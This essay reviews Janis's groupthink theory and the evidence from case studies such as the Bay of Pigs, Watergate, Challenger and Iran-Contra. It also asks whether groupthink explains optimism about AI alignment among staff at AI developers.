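# Groupthink theory: how well the evidence supports it, and whether it explains optimism about alignment inside AI developers

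## Janis's theory and the claim about AI developers

Groupthink is a theory in social psychology about how close-knit groups come to make bad decisions. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, proposed it in 1971 to explain how able and experienced American officials had approved disastrous policies, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of close-knit groups want agreement so much that they stop weighing their options realistically. The term is now used well beyond foreign policy. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, lists writers who have used it to explain the Volkswagen emissions scandal, Brexit and the Salem witch trials, and notes that Dominic Cummings used it 15 times in his evidence to the British parliament about the Covid-19 pandemic.

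Critics now make a similar complaint about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They say the staff share an unjustified confidence that they can keep those systems under control. Judging the complaint requires an exact account of both what Janis claimed and what the critics think the staff believe.

### Where the word comes from

William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in the American business magazine *Fortune* in March 1952, and he meant something different by it than Janis did. Whyte (1952), in *Groupthink*, attacked "rationalized conformity", an openly argued philosophy in which the group's values are right and good as well as convenient, rather than "mere instinctive conformity", which he regarded as a permanent human failing. Its followers, as he described them, held that ethics are relative, that the behaviour that matters is whatever keeps the group harmonious,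 and that scientific technique is the way to produce it. His evidence came from schools, personnel courses, magazine fiction and a bestselling novel about the navy. Unlike the people Janis described, who do not know they have a problem, Whyte's groupthinkers would have defended their creed to anyone who asked.

Management textbooks teach Janis's version, and Pol, Bridgman and Cummings, in *Whyte-Out*, examine how Whyte's role came to be forgotten. Janis cited George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wanted a word of the same kind as "doublethink". Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, quote his remark that "the invidiousness is intentional". The term has been pejorative from the start, which makes it easy to use against people one disagrees with.

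Janis sketched the theory in *Psychology Today* in 1971, expanded it into a book in 1972 and revised the book in 1982. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, traces what changed. For the 1972 book, Janis compared four decisions that went badly with two that went well, and drew from them the signs of groupthink and four conditions that produce it. He then studied the Watergate cover-up, which suggested two more conditions: members who think alike, and high stress from outside threats. He also added low self-esteem, although he had not found it in the Watergate group. This is a normal way to build a theory, but the cases that supplied its parts cannot serve as independent tests of those parts.

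### The causal chain

In the mature form of the theory, certain conditions (the antecedents) produce a tendency to seek agreement, which Janis called concurrence-seeking. This tendency appears as eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides, and these defects make a good outcome unlikely.

Janis's causal chain begins with cohesion, the strength of the ties that hold a group together. He treated moderate or high cohesion as necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. In *Groupthink*, he argued that the more amiability and team spirit there is among the members of a policy-making group, the greater the danger that groupthink will replace independent critical thinking. Later experiments found only weak support for cohesion's role.

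Janis himself raised the obvious objection that people who feel accepted by a group have less reason to fear punishment for speaking up, so cohesive groups ought to hear more dissent. He agreed that fear silences members of such groups less often, but argued that they can conform without being threatened. They take on the group's norms as their own and feel an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, so they become inclined to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. This makes the theory harder to test, because a person in this state will sincerely deny feeling any pressure.

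Because cohesion alone is not enough, Janis added two further sets of antecedents. He called one set structural faults of the organisation:

- Insulation, which keeps the group away from outside opinion.
- A directive leader, who states a preferred solution early and promotes it.
- No established procedure for searching out and comparing options methodically.
- Members with similar social backgrounds and similar ideology.

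The other set concerns the situation. The group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Its members may also have temporarily low self-esteem because they recently failed, the task looks too hard, or every available option seems morally wrong.

The role of stress comes from a theory about individuals that Janis developed with the psychologist Leon Mann in 1977. As Aldag and Fuller summarise it, people think differently about vital, emotionally loaded questions than about routine ones. The stress of such questions pushes them into "defensive avoidance", in which they search less carefully, distort the meaning of warnings, forget inconvenient facts and make excuses for the course they are on. Janis and Mann described groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance.

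Concurrence-seeking is the middle step in the chain. The symptoms matter because observers usually have to infer it from what members say and do. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists the symptoms under the three headings Janis used in 1982.

Overestimating the group:

- Illusion of invulnerability. Members feel reassured in the face of obvious dangers, become over-optimistic and take extraordinary risks.
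- Belief in the group's inherent morality. Members stop asking about the ethical consequences of what they decide.

Closed-mindedness:

- Collective rationalisation. Members jointly construct reasons to discount warnings and bad news.
- Stereotypes of outsiders. Members see opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to matter.

Pressure toward uniformity:

- Self-censorship. Members keep quiet about their misgivings and play them down even to themselves.
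- Illusion of unanimity. Everyone takes silence for agreement.
- Direct pressure on dissenters. Members lean on anyone who questions the group's shared assumptions.
- Mindguards. Some members appoint themselves to shield the leader and their colleagues from unwelcome information.

Several of these symptoms reinforce one another. When members censor themselves, the group appears unanimous, and people who respect each other's judgement take unanimity as a sign that the view is correct. Groups can also put pressure on dissenters without silencing them. Janis described groups that "domesticate" a doubter, who remains welcome as long as he keeps his criticism away from outsiders and does not challenge the fundamental assumptions behind earlier decisions. A group that includes a sceptic can therefore still show groupthink.

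From the symptoms come the defects, which are faults in the work of deciding:

1. The group surveys too few alternatives, often only two.
2. It does not survey its objectives, or the values at stake in the choice.
3. It fails to re-examine the option it first preferred after new risks come to light.
4. It fails to look again at options it rejected, to see whether it missed benefits or could reduce the costs.
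5. It searches poorly for information and makes little use of experts.
6. It handles information selectively, welcoming facts that favour its choice and ignoring the rest.
7. It makes no contingency plans for foreseeable setbacks.

The 1971 article listed only six of these. It omitted the failure to survey objectives, which appears in the later versions, including the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki's summary of the 1982 book.

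The chain ends in a low probability of success, so the outcome alone cannot establish whether groupthink occurred. A group with every defect on the list may succeed by luck, and a careful group may fail because of events it could not have foreseen.

Janis contrasted groupthink with the vigilant decision, which a group reaches after a careful search and open criticism. Rose lists nine recommendations from Janis's 1982 book for reaching such decisions. They include having leaders hold back their own preferences at first, setting separate groups to work on the same question, bringing in outside experts to challenge the core members, appointing a devil's advocate at every meeting and holding a "second chance" meeting before the decision becomes public. The list shows that Janis thought groupthink could be treated by correcting structural faults, since nearly all of the recommendations address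 those faults and none tries to reduce the members' liking for each other.

### How strict a diagnosis Janis wanted

Janis defined the scope of his theory more narrowly than most people who use it. He wrote about small policy-making groups. Esser recounts that when another researcher objected that Nixon's circle during Watergate had not been cohesive, Janis replied that the group that mattered was five men, not twelve. Aldag argues from Janis's reasoning and examples that the theory applies to decisions made under extreme stress, when severe threats and often a shortage of time get in the way of careful thought, and that Janis did not think it covered ordinary decisions.

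The other limit is the evidence Janis required. In his 1989 book *Crucial Decisions*, he wrote that an investigator has to establish that "practically all the symptoms were manifested", not just a few of the eight, and that the antecedents and the defects were present too. This standard is reasonable. Janis allowed in his 1971 article that any in-group may show one symptom or another from time to time without any effect on the quality of its decisions, so requiring only a couple of symptoms would mean diagnosing groupthink in nearly every committee.

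Janis did not always keep to his own standard. Elsewhere in *Crucial Decisions*, in a passage that Aldag and Fuller quote, he advised leaders to counteract "concurrence-seeking or 'groupthink'", as though the two were the same. On the strict reading, concurrence-seeking is only one link in the chain that makes up groupthink. Some of the later confusion over the word therefore started with Janis.

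### Four meanings of one word

The management scholars Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller examined that confusion in 1998 and found at least four meanings in use. Aldag restates them in his 2022 article.

In its loosest defensible sense, groupthink means relying too much on seeking agreement. This certainly happens, but psychologists knew about it well before Janis. In the early 1930s, Richard Schanck wrote about "pluralistic ignorance", where each member who dislikes a proposal assumes he is alone and so says nothing. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed people going along with a majority that was plainly wrong. Evidence that groups rely too much on seeking agreement therefore supports Schanck and Asch at least as much as it supports Janis.

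Janis himself used "groupthink" to mean the complete causal sequence, in which antecedents lead to concurrence-seeking, which leads to symptoms, then defects, and then a poor outcome. This version contains the most claims, so it can be wrong in the most ways.

Other writers use "groupthink" for a cluster of undesirable traits that highly cohesive groups develop. Aldag finds no evidence that these traits occur together or that they are strongest in the most cohesive groups.

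Finally, some people call any group process groupthink if it came before a bad result. This is circular, because they diagnose groupthink from the bad result and then use groupthink to explain that result. Every failure would be groupthink by definition, so no failure could count against this version of the theory.

The circular use of the theory is tempting when the outcome is already known. The outcome of AI development is not known, but a critic who is sure that the companies are heading for disaster can make a similar mistake by treating their staff's disagreement as a symptom of groupthink. This assumes that the staff are wrong, which is the point in dispute. Even if they are wrong, the critic needs evidence about how they reached their view to show groupthink.

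### AI developers and the charge of optimism

In this report, an AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard partly because engineers train a model on large amounts of data and feedback instead of writing rules for all its behaviour. They then test it, but good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour in untested situations. The stakes rise with the model's abilities, and a system that outperforms people at most things could be catastrophic if it pursues the wrong aim.

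Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of the AI companies were also voicing this worry before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. If a large part of the field thinks the risk is that high, uniform optimism inside the companies would need explaining.

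Critics differ on whether the leaders or the staff are the optimists. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders have voiced strong optimism about controllability and have never made clear what would lead them to stop, even though the company's published views committed it to take pessimistic scenarios seriously and to sound the alarm if the evidence pointed that way. By contrast, a commenter in *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a discussion on LessWrong, finds it baffling that the heads of AI companies talk publicly about human extinction while most of their own employees do not take them seriously, and wonders whether a taboo stops people from discussing the disagreement. Someone replies that this is normal, since managers everywhere find it hard to make employees believe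 specific things.

The difference matters for a diagnosis of groupthink because, in Janis's theory, a directive leader pulls members toward the leader's own view. Optimistic leaders with optimistic staff would at least fit that pattern, but alarmed leaders with relaxed staff would not, unless the relevant group is a smaller team with its own leader and consensus. Either version could also be wrong about the staff. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported in September that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning.

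Much of the muddle comes from the phrase "optimistic about alignment", which covers three separate beliefs:

- Researchers can solve alignment in time, before anyone builds systems too powerful to correct.
- The company's own methods will solve it.
- The world is safer if this company leads the field than if a rival does.

The belief that alignment can be solved in time is about a technical problem and a timetable. People outside the companies can hold it as easily as people inside, and it doesn't make any particular employer look good. Someone might hold it because researchers have solved past problems in machine learning, or because AI systems can now help with the research. Someone else might reject it because there seems to be too little time.

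The belief that the company's own methods will work in time is stronger than the belief that alignment is solvable in time. A researcher can hold the second while thinking that nobody at the company has found the solution. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the same resignation by agreeing with the departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, and adding that Anthropic had no plan yet. His remark is about the company's present methods and leaves open whether he expects someone to find a plan in time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that how people judge the company depends on much the same question. He writes that Anthropic looks very good to those who think the problems are hard but within reach of its approaches, and that anyone who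 thinks the problems go well beyond that should find the outlook grim for everyone.

An employee can believe that her company should lead without being optimistic, because the belief only compares her company with its rivals. She might put the chance of catastrophe at one in three if her company stays ahead and at one in two if a less careful rival does. That difference could be her reason for working there, even though she would be a pessimist by any ordinary standard. Mowshowitz allows for this position when he writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

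It is also the belief that staff have most reason to share, since it is a common justification for working at such a company. Almost all of a workforce could agree on it while being evenly divided on whether alignment is solvable. An outsider who heard only the agreement might well report uniform optimism.

The three beliefs also match Janis's symptoms differently. Unjustified faith in the company's methods would look most like the illusion of invulnerability. Confidence that the company ought to lead is closer to belief in the group's inherent morality, perhaps combined with a stereotyped view of rivals. The belief that alignment is solvable matches none of the eight symptoms well, because it is not about the group. Janis's standard requires practically all of the symptoms, as well as the antecedents and the defects, so matching one or two falls far short of it. His theory also concerns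 a small group making a particular decision, such as whether to release a model, not a climate of opinion among thousands of people across a company.

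## Narrative case studies of failed decisions

According to a Western Oregon University account of his research, Janis got the idea for groupthink while reading about the Bay of Pigs, then looked for common themes in other American foreign-policy failures. Many later writers have worked similarly. They read the memoirs and official inquiries on one decision, then match what happened to the antecedents, symptoms and defects that the theory describes. These case studies are vivid and did much to make the theory popular, but they depend heavily on the judgement of whoever does the matching.

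### The Bay of Pigs as Janis told it

On 17 April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles that the CIA had armed and directed landed at the Bay of Pigs, hoping to topple Fidel Castro. According to *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles*, Castro's forces killed or captured almost the entire brigade within days. John F. Kennedy, who had been president for less than three months, had inherited the plan from the Eisenhower administration. He approved it after a series of meetings with some of the ablest people in American government, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide.

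According to E-International Relations' *‘Groupthink’ and US Foreign Policy*, the White House attributed the failure to four factors: political miscalculation, a new administration working inside an old bureaucracy, secrecy so tight that it excluded experts, and threats to personal reputation and status. Janis accepted that all four were present. He thought they would have been a plausible explanation if the advisers had met hurriedly once or twice, but the administration had nearly three months to examine the plan.

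Some of Janis's antecedents are easy to find here. Secrecy kept out people who knew Cuba, so the group was insulated, and it had no routine for comparing the CIA's plan with alternatives. Kennedy's leadership is harder to classify. Janis thought Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room, which is unexpected in a directive leader. But Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether anyone else shared it, so the plan's sponsors dominated the discussion. The evidence of stress is weaker. The group had nearly three months to decide, although a new president facing a hostile government ninety miles from Florida had reasons other than time to feel under pressure.

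Janis spent most of his account on the symptoms. He saw an illusion of invulnerability in the group's belief that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, which persisted after news of the plan began to leak. He saw stereotyping in how the advisers underestimated Castro. They wrongly believed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy his air force before the landing, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade from the beach, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings in support of the exiles. Janis conceded that much of the blame lay with faulty intelligence, but he thought it telling that none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

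The remaining evidence is mostly about objections that the group did not discuss. Schlesinger objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, then kept quiet in the meetings and later wrote that he bitterly reproached himself for it. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright, who was not in the group, to put his misgivings to the advisers, then went on to the next item without asking for reactions. At the most crucial meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but passed over Schlesinger, whose doubts he knew about. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that "the President has made up his mind. Don't push it any further."

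Janis called Robert Kennedy a mindguard for this. He also called Rusk one for not passing on the objections of three officials outside the group, including Rusk's own under-secretary and intelligence chief. Schlesinger remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus" at the meetings. Janis found the consensus was an illusion, because Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held very different assumptions about the plan.

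The fit is good, but the evidence is narrower than it looks. In this article Janis gave no example of collective rationalisation from the Bay of Pigs and instead illustrated it with two of his other cases. Before the bombing of North Vietnam began, some of President Lyndon Johnson's officials predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the enemy to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if that failed, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, Admiral Kimmel and his staff convinced themselves that Japan would never dare to attack Hawaii because it would surely lose the war that followed.

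Five of the seven symptoms that Janis found at the Bay of Pigs depend at least partly on Schlesinger: his memorandum, his silence, the vote that passed him over, his phrase about consensus and the conversation at the party. The seven symptoms are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. Schlesinger may well have been right, but he was writing a memoir after the plan had failed, and he had reason to explain why he had not done more to stop it.

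Schlesinger's behaviour also fits Janis's mechanism poorly. Janis thought that members of a cohesive group come to believe sincerely in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, but Schlesinger never believed in the invasion. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and, according to Esser, concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved compliance, in which people agree in public but disagree in private. He thought that members of the other groups had really changed their minds.

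The group may not have been cohesive. *Beyond Groupthink*, a 1997 collection edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, includes a chapter on whether Kennedy's advisers suffered from "newgroup syndrome". In this syndrome, members of a newly formed group do not yet know where they stand or how much they may say, so they defer to the leader or to whoever seems to know most. On that reading, Schlesinger kept quiet because the group's ties were too weak, not too strong as Janis argued.

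### The missile crisis as a comparison

Eighteen months later, in October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy called together a group that, Janis wrote, had essentially the same members as before. This time the advisers compared several responses, including air strikes and an invasion, and settled on a naval blockade. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

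Kennedy had changed how the group worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely, and the members split into smaller groups that drafted rival plans and criticised each other's. Janis took many of his recommendations from this case and from the other successful decision he studied, the Marshall Plan of American aid to rebuild Europe after the Second World War.

This comparison is the strongest reasoning in Janis's case studies because nearly the same people made both decisions. The advisers were not much more capable eighteen months later, and they had probably grown closer, so too much cohesion can't explain why they did worse the first time. If anything on Janis's list explains the difference, it is the structural faults, which Kennedy had corrected before the second decision.

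Other things had also changed by 1962. The advisers had been through a humiliating failure together. They had also had time to get used to each other, so newgroup syndrome predicts the improvement about as well as groupthink does. And they were looking at photographs, whereas in 1961 they had been looking at a plan whose sponsors vouched for it. A single pair of decisions cannot separate these explanations. The good outcome also depended partly on a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told only some of the advisers about the promise, so the outcome did not come entirely from the group's deliberations.

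McCauley argued that the missile crisis contained two decisions. The group first decided quickly that the United States had to make a tough, military response, and McCauley thought that groupthink was at work in that choice. The members then carefully considered which military response to make, the stage that Janis admired. If McCauley is right, the same people showed both groupthink and vigilance within a few days, and a decision that involved groupthink ended well.

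### Kramer's re-reading from later records

Janis had to work from what was public around 1970. By 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford University, could use declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since. He concluded that much of this evidence went against Janis, who had given too much weight to the members' wish to preserve the group and too little to how Kennedy and Johnson saw their options. In Kramer's account, both presidents judged the alternatives mainly by their political consequences and especially wanted to avoid political losses and damage to their reputations. He allowed that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed the flaws to political psychology rather than small-group dynamics.

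The Bay of Pigs decision could have worked this way. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans during the 1960 campaign for letting Castro establish himself. If he had then cancelled a plan he inherited from Eisenhower, who had commanded the Normandy landings, more than a thousand disappointed exiles could have told the newspapers. A president who worried enough about that might approve a poor plan even after a completely frank discussion.

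Janis knew about such motives, since the official explanation, which he found incomplete, included both political miscalculation and threats to reputation. He and Kramer therefore disagree about how much each factor contributed, which is hard to settle from documents. But the answer affects whether getting advisers to air their doubts would help. On Janis's account, Kennedy would probably have dropped or changed the plan if they had done so, while on Kramer's he could have heard every doubt and still gone ahead, because cancelling would have harmed him just as much.

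Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, introduced the journal issue that carried Kramer's article. They stated his conclusion more mildly than he did, writing that motives such as the wish to keep political power may produce groupthink in government. This version keeps Janis's term "groupthink" but replaces much of his explanation for it.

Before Kennedy took office, aides to Richard Bissell, the CIA official who ran the operation, judged that overthrowing Castro was "unachievable" under either of two plans they had considered, according to History News Network. One plan would have sent small teams into Cuba to work with dissidents, and the other would have landed well over a thousand men with heavy air support. The article reports finding no sign that Bissell told the president-elect, so this crucial judgement may never have reached Kennedy.

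A group cannot weigh a warning it never receives, however well it argues. It seems simpler to say that Bissell was protecting his own project than to call him a mindguard, as a defender of Janis could. Mindguards protect a complacency that the group already shares, and Kennedy's group did not yet exist.

### Watergate and the edges of the group

In June 1972 men working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Nixon and his aides then tried to conceal the White House's involvement. Janis came to regard the cover-up as his best example of groupthink.

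The social psychologist Bertram Raven had already studied Nixon's circle in 1974. He mapped the relations among twelve men and found little of the mutual liking or team spirit that Janis's theory requires. Nixon's men were loyal to him and badly wanted to belong to the group, and Raven was willing to call that another kind of cohesion. Janis answered by narrowing the group to five men: Nixon, H. R. Haldeman, John Ehrlichman, John Dean and Charles Colson. He also disputed Raven's finding that Dean was on bad terms with Haldeman and Ehrlichman, saying they got along when they made the crucial decisions.

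Janis may have been right, since a president's real decisions often come from a handful of people. But his theory has no rule for deciding in advance who belongs to the group. An analyst who can draw the boundary after learning who liked whom can usually find a cohesive group somewhere.

In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), Raven suggested that both groups had developed a "runaway norm", a standard of behaviour that keeps escalating. In Nixon's circle, for example, aides could show their loyalty by being tougher on the president's enemies than the previous aide had been. People who compete for a leader's approval in this way need not like each other.

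### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because cold weather made the seals less reliable. NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked in private, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

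Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck diagnosed groupthink in 1991, using the report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident. They found a cohesive and insulated group whose leaders promoted a preferred solution, all eight symptoms and five of the seven defects. They also proposed a change to the theory, in which time pressure and the leader's style affect how strongly a group's other characteristics lead to symptoms. Esser read the same report for a lecture in 1995 and reached the same verdict, but he did not find the same things. The readings of Watergate differ in much the same way:

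| Decision | Reader | Antecedents found | Symptoms not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Raven, 1974 | 2 | Rationalisation, stereotypes |
| Watergate cover-up | Janis, 1982 | 6 | Belief in the group's morality |
| Challenger launch | Moorhead, Ference and Neck, 1991 | 3 | None |
| Challenger launch | Esser, 1995 | 6 | Invulnerability, belief in the group's morality, stereotypes |

For each decision, the two readings conflict on three of the eight symptoms. Some of the gap may come from what each reader was looking for, but the readers were specialists, and the two decisions are among the best documented in modern American history. Whether the Challenger launch meets Janis's standard of practically all the symptoms depends on whose reading of the report is used. Analysts also disagree about whether the people involved were close. Turner and Pratkanis note that Raven's study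 of Nixon's White House and an earlier study of the Challenger decision both found little evidence of cohesion in the sense of mutual liking.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the disaster to years of earlier judgements rather than to one bad meeting. In 1981, engineers examining the boosters from the second shuttle flight found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They worked out how much erosion a seal could survive, concluded that a safety margin remained and took the problem through the required reviews as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they did the same again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People followed the rules, and each judgement looked reasonable beside the one before it, but over several years they came to accept damage that would have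 alarmed them at the start.

Her account of the final evening also differs from the groupthink version. Thirty-four people in three places took part in the telephone conference, whereas Janis described a small, amiable group. Some people with doubts stayed silent, but Thiokol's engineers objected openly. They lost largely because they could not support their objection with the kind of numerical evidence that NASA's procedures required.

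Vaughan's explanation covers more of the facts, because it accounts for the earlier flights that went ahead with a known problem and without a crisis meeting. It also makes the usual remedies look weak, since a devil's advocate at the last conference would have been arguing against a definition of acceptable risk that NASA had built up over years. But it leaves something for groupthink to explain, because the final decision involved direct pressure by almost any definition. Thiokol's engineers had persuaded their own company that afternoon, but it reversed its position that evening after one senior manager told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

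### Iraq's weapons and British Covid policy

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In a July 2004 report, the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed a "group think" dynamic. It said analysts and their managers had presumed that the weapons existed, so they treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down contrary evidence. The committee also criticised the agencies for failing to use their own methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates and red teams, which are groups assigned to attack a plan or conclusion.

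Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had long studied intelligence failures, thought this diagnosis was wrong. Janis wrote about small groups whose members meet face to face and value each other's company. The Iraq estimates came from many analysts in rival agencies, some of whom disagreed sharply. For example, specialists at the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Jervis argued that the belief in the weapons lasted mainly because it was plausible. Saddam Hussein had owned and used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors, so analysts interpreted new evidence in that light.

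Jervis has the stronger argument if groupthink means what Janis meant. The committee identified a real fault, but an analyst working alone can hold an untested assumption just as firmly as one in a close-knit team. Popular accounts add to the confusion by applying the term to a different group. The senators placed groupthink in the intelligence agencies, but CNM's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making* places it in the White House, tracing it from Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers to those of a later president.

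British arguments about Covid-19 have used the concept even more loosely. The Week's *‘Dominic Cummings was right’* describes a report in which MPs blamed the slow response on groupthink among ministers, scientists and officials. The BMJ's *Why “groupthink” detracts from an explanation of the organisational failures* (2021) suggests that the concept may hide the real reasons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) concluded that poor preparation was "at least in part" the result of groupthink, but it defined the word only as people in a group thinking about the same things in the same way, and conceded that the term on its own is "simply a description of an outcome". On the response itself, the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes a Cabinet that was often sidelined and a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government, which is very different from the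 cosy agreement that worried Janis.

### Iran-Contra and collective overoptimism

In Janis's account, group members are anxious, and they agree because agreement comforts people who face a threat and see no good way out. The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart argued in 1990 that some groups make similar mistakes in a much more cheerful mood, and he used the Iran-Contra affair to develop the point.

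In 1985 and 1986 officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. They passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred the administration from arming. 't Hart found three antecedents of groupthink in the case: cohesion, insulation and a leader who promoted a solution. He also found all eight symptoms and a poor decision process, whose worst fault was failing to consider risks.

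He therefore divided groupthink into two types. In collective avoidance, Janis's original kind, a group expects to fail and defends itself against the stress. In collective overoptimism, members see an opportunity for great success, become overconfident and take reckless chances.

't Hart also changed the explanation of why members go along. He argued that Reagan's men did not need team spirit because their strong ties to the leader produced "anticipatory compliance", meaning that they did what they thought Reagan wanted without waiting for him to say so. The testimony of John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, illustrates how this could happen without pressure from a meeting. Poindexter told Congress in 1987 that he had not informed Reagan about the money for the Contras because he wanted the president to be able to deny knowing about it, and that he was sure Reagan would have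 approved.

't Hart and his colleagues argued that telling members they will have to answer for a decision, especially as individuals, should help prevent avoidant groupthink but not the overoptimistic kind. That makes sense, since people who are confident of success have little reason to worry about answering for the result.

Overoptimism is also the version of groupthink that best fits the charge against AI developers, because it does not require a group to be under threat or its members to be fond of one another. A company's staff could believe they were close to a historic achievement and be guided by what they thought its leaders wanted to hear. But 't Hart's theory is harder to refute than Janis's, because it does not require mutual affection and accepts both dread and elation as causes, so it fits far more decisions. The Iran-Contra case is also not a very severe test of the revision,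 since 't Hart analysed it partly to illustrate his model.

### How the choice of cases limits the evidence

Researchers studied nearly all of these decisions because they had gone wrong. The further cases Janis suggested in 1982 were also poor decisions. Esser counted ten confirmed cases of groupthink and five of vigilant decision-making from 25 years of work, much of which reanalysed the same five failures.

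A collection of failures cannot show that the symptoms cause failure. Suppose researchers found self-censorship in nine out of ten disastrous decisions. If it also occurred in nine out of ten successful decisions, finding it would not help us predict how a decision would turn out. If it occurred in three out of ten successful decisions, finding it would triple our estimate of the odds of failure. Narrative studies don't provide the figure for successes. People often keep quiet in meetings, usually without any disaster following, and researchers don't write case studies of those meetings.

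The few successes in the literature are unusual. Besides the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis, they include the jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking in 1984. Neck and Moorhead found five of the antecedents in that jury but no symptoms or defects, and they credited this mostly to its methodical procedure. The case is useful because it shows a group avoiding groupthink under conditions that should have encouraged it. But a celebrity trial is no more typical than the Bay of Pigs, and the literature still lacks ordinary decisions that turned out tolerably well.

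Hindsight affects what analysts notice as well as which cases they choose. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a landmark on the coast near Honolulu. Janis thought that laughing at a danger signal was characteristic of groupthink. If the carriers had been in port in Japan, nobody would have remembered the joke. Hindsight also affects the witnesses, because most of them wrote their memoirs or testified after they knew the outcome.

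Some researchers have set stricter rules for what counts as evidence of groupthink. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin studied a controversy at Kent State University, where the trustees decided to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the students whom National Guardsmen had shot in 1970. They required at least two examples of every antecedent and symptom, never used one example as evidence for two items, discarded evidence if another source questioned its validity, and consulted many kinds of source. They still found all seven antecedents and seven of the eight symptoms. Such rules restrain researchers who are eager to find groupthink, and would have reduced the weight given to Schlesinger's recollections in the Bay of Pigs case. But Hensley and Griffin also started with a decision that had gone badly, and their rules cannot correct for that.

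Different methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same decision, as with the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, in which eight servicemen died. In 1984, Steve Smith found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to send the mission, although he did not examine the antecedents or the defects. When Philip Tetlock and his colleagues later scored the decision with a standard set of ratings, it did not fit the groupthink pattern.

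## Case studies scored with numbers

Tetlock's team disagreed with Smith about the Iran rescue partly because it used a different method. It rated that decision and nine others on the same set of statements, then calculated how closely each decision resembled groupthink. From the late 1970s, several researchers similarly tried to turn histories into data. They set rules for what to count and, in most studies, applied the same rules to good and bad decisions. This makes the results harder to slant than a narrative, but the scores can only be as reliable as the histories they are based on.

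### Coding what people said

In 1979, Philip Tetlock studied public statements by the main decision-makers in five of Janis's cases. Janis had classed three as groupthink (the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam and Harry Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950) and two as good decisions (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis).

Tetlock looked for traces of three symptoms. He predicted that leaders who had rationalised away the difficulties would describe the issues simply, leaders who believed in their group would praise their own side, and leaders who stereotyped their opponents would disparage them. Esser reports that leaders in the groupthink cases did speak more simply and praise their own side more, but did not disparage their opponents more.

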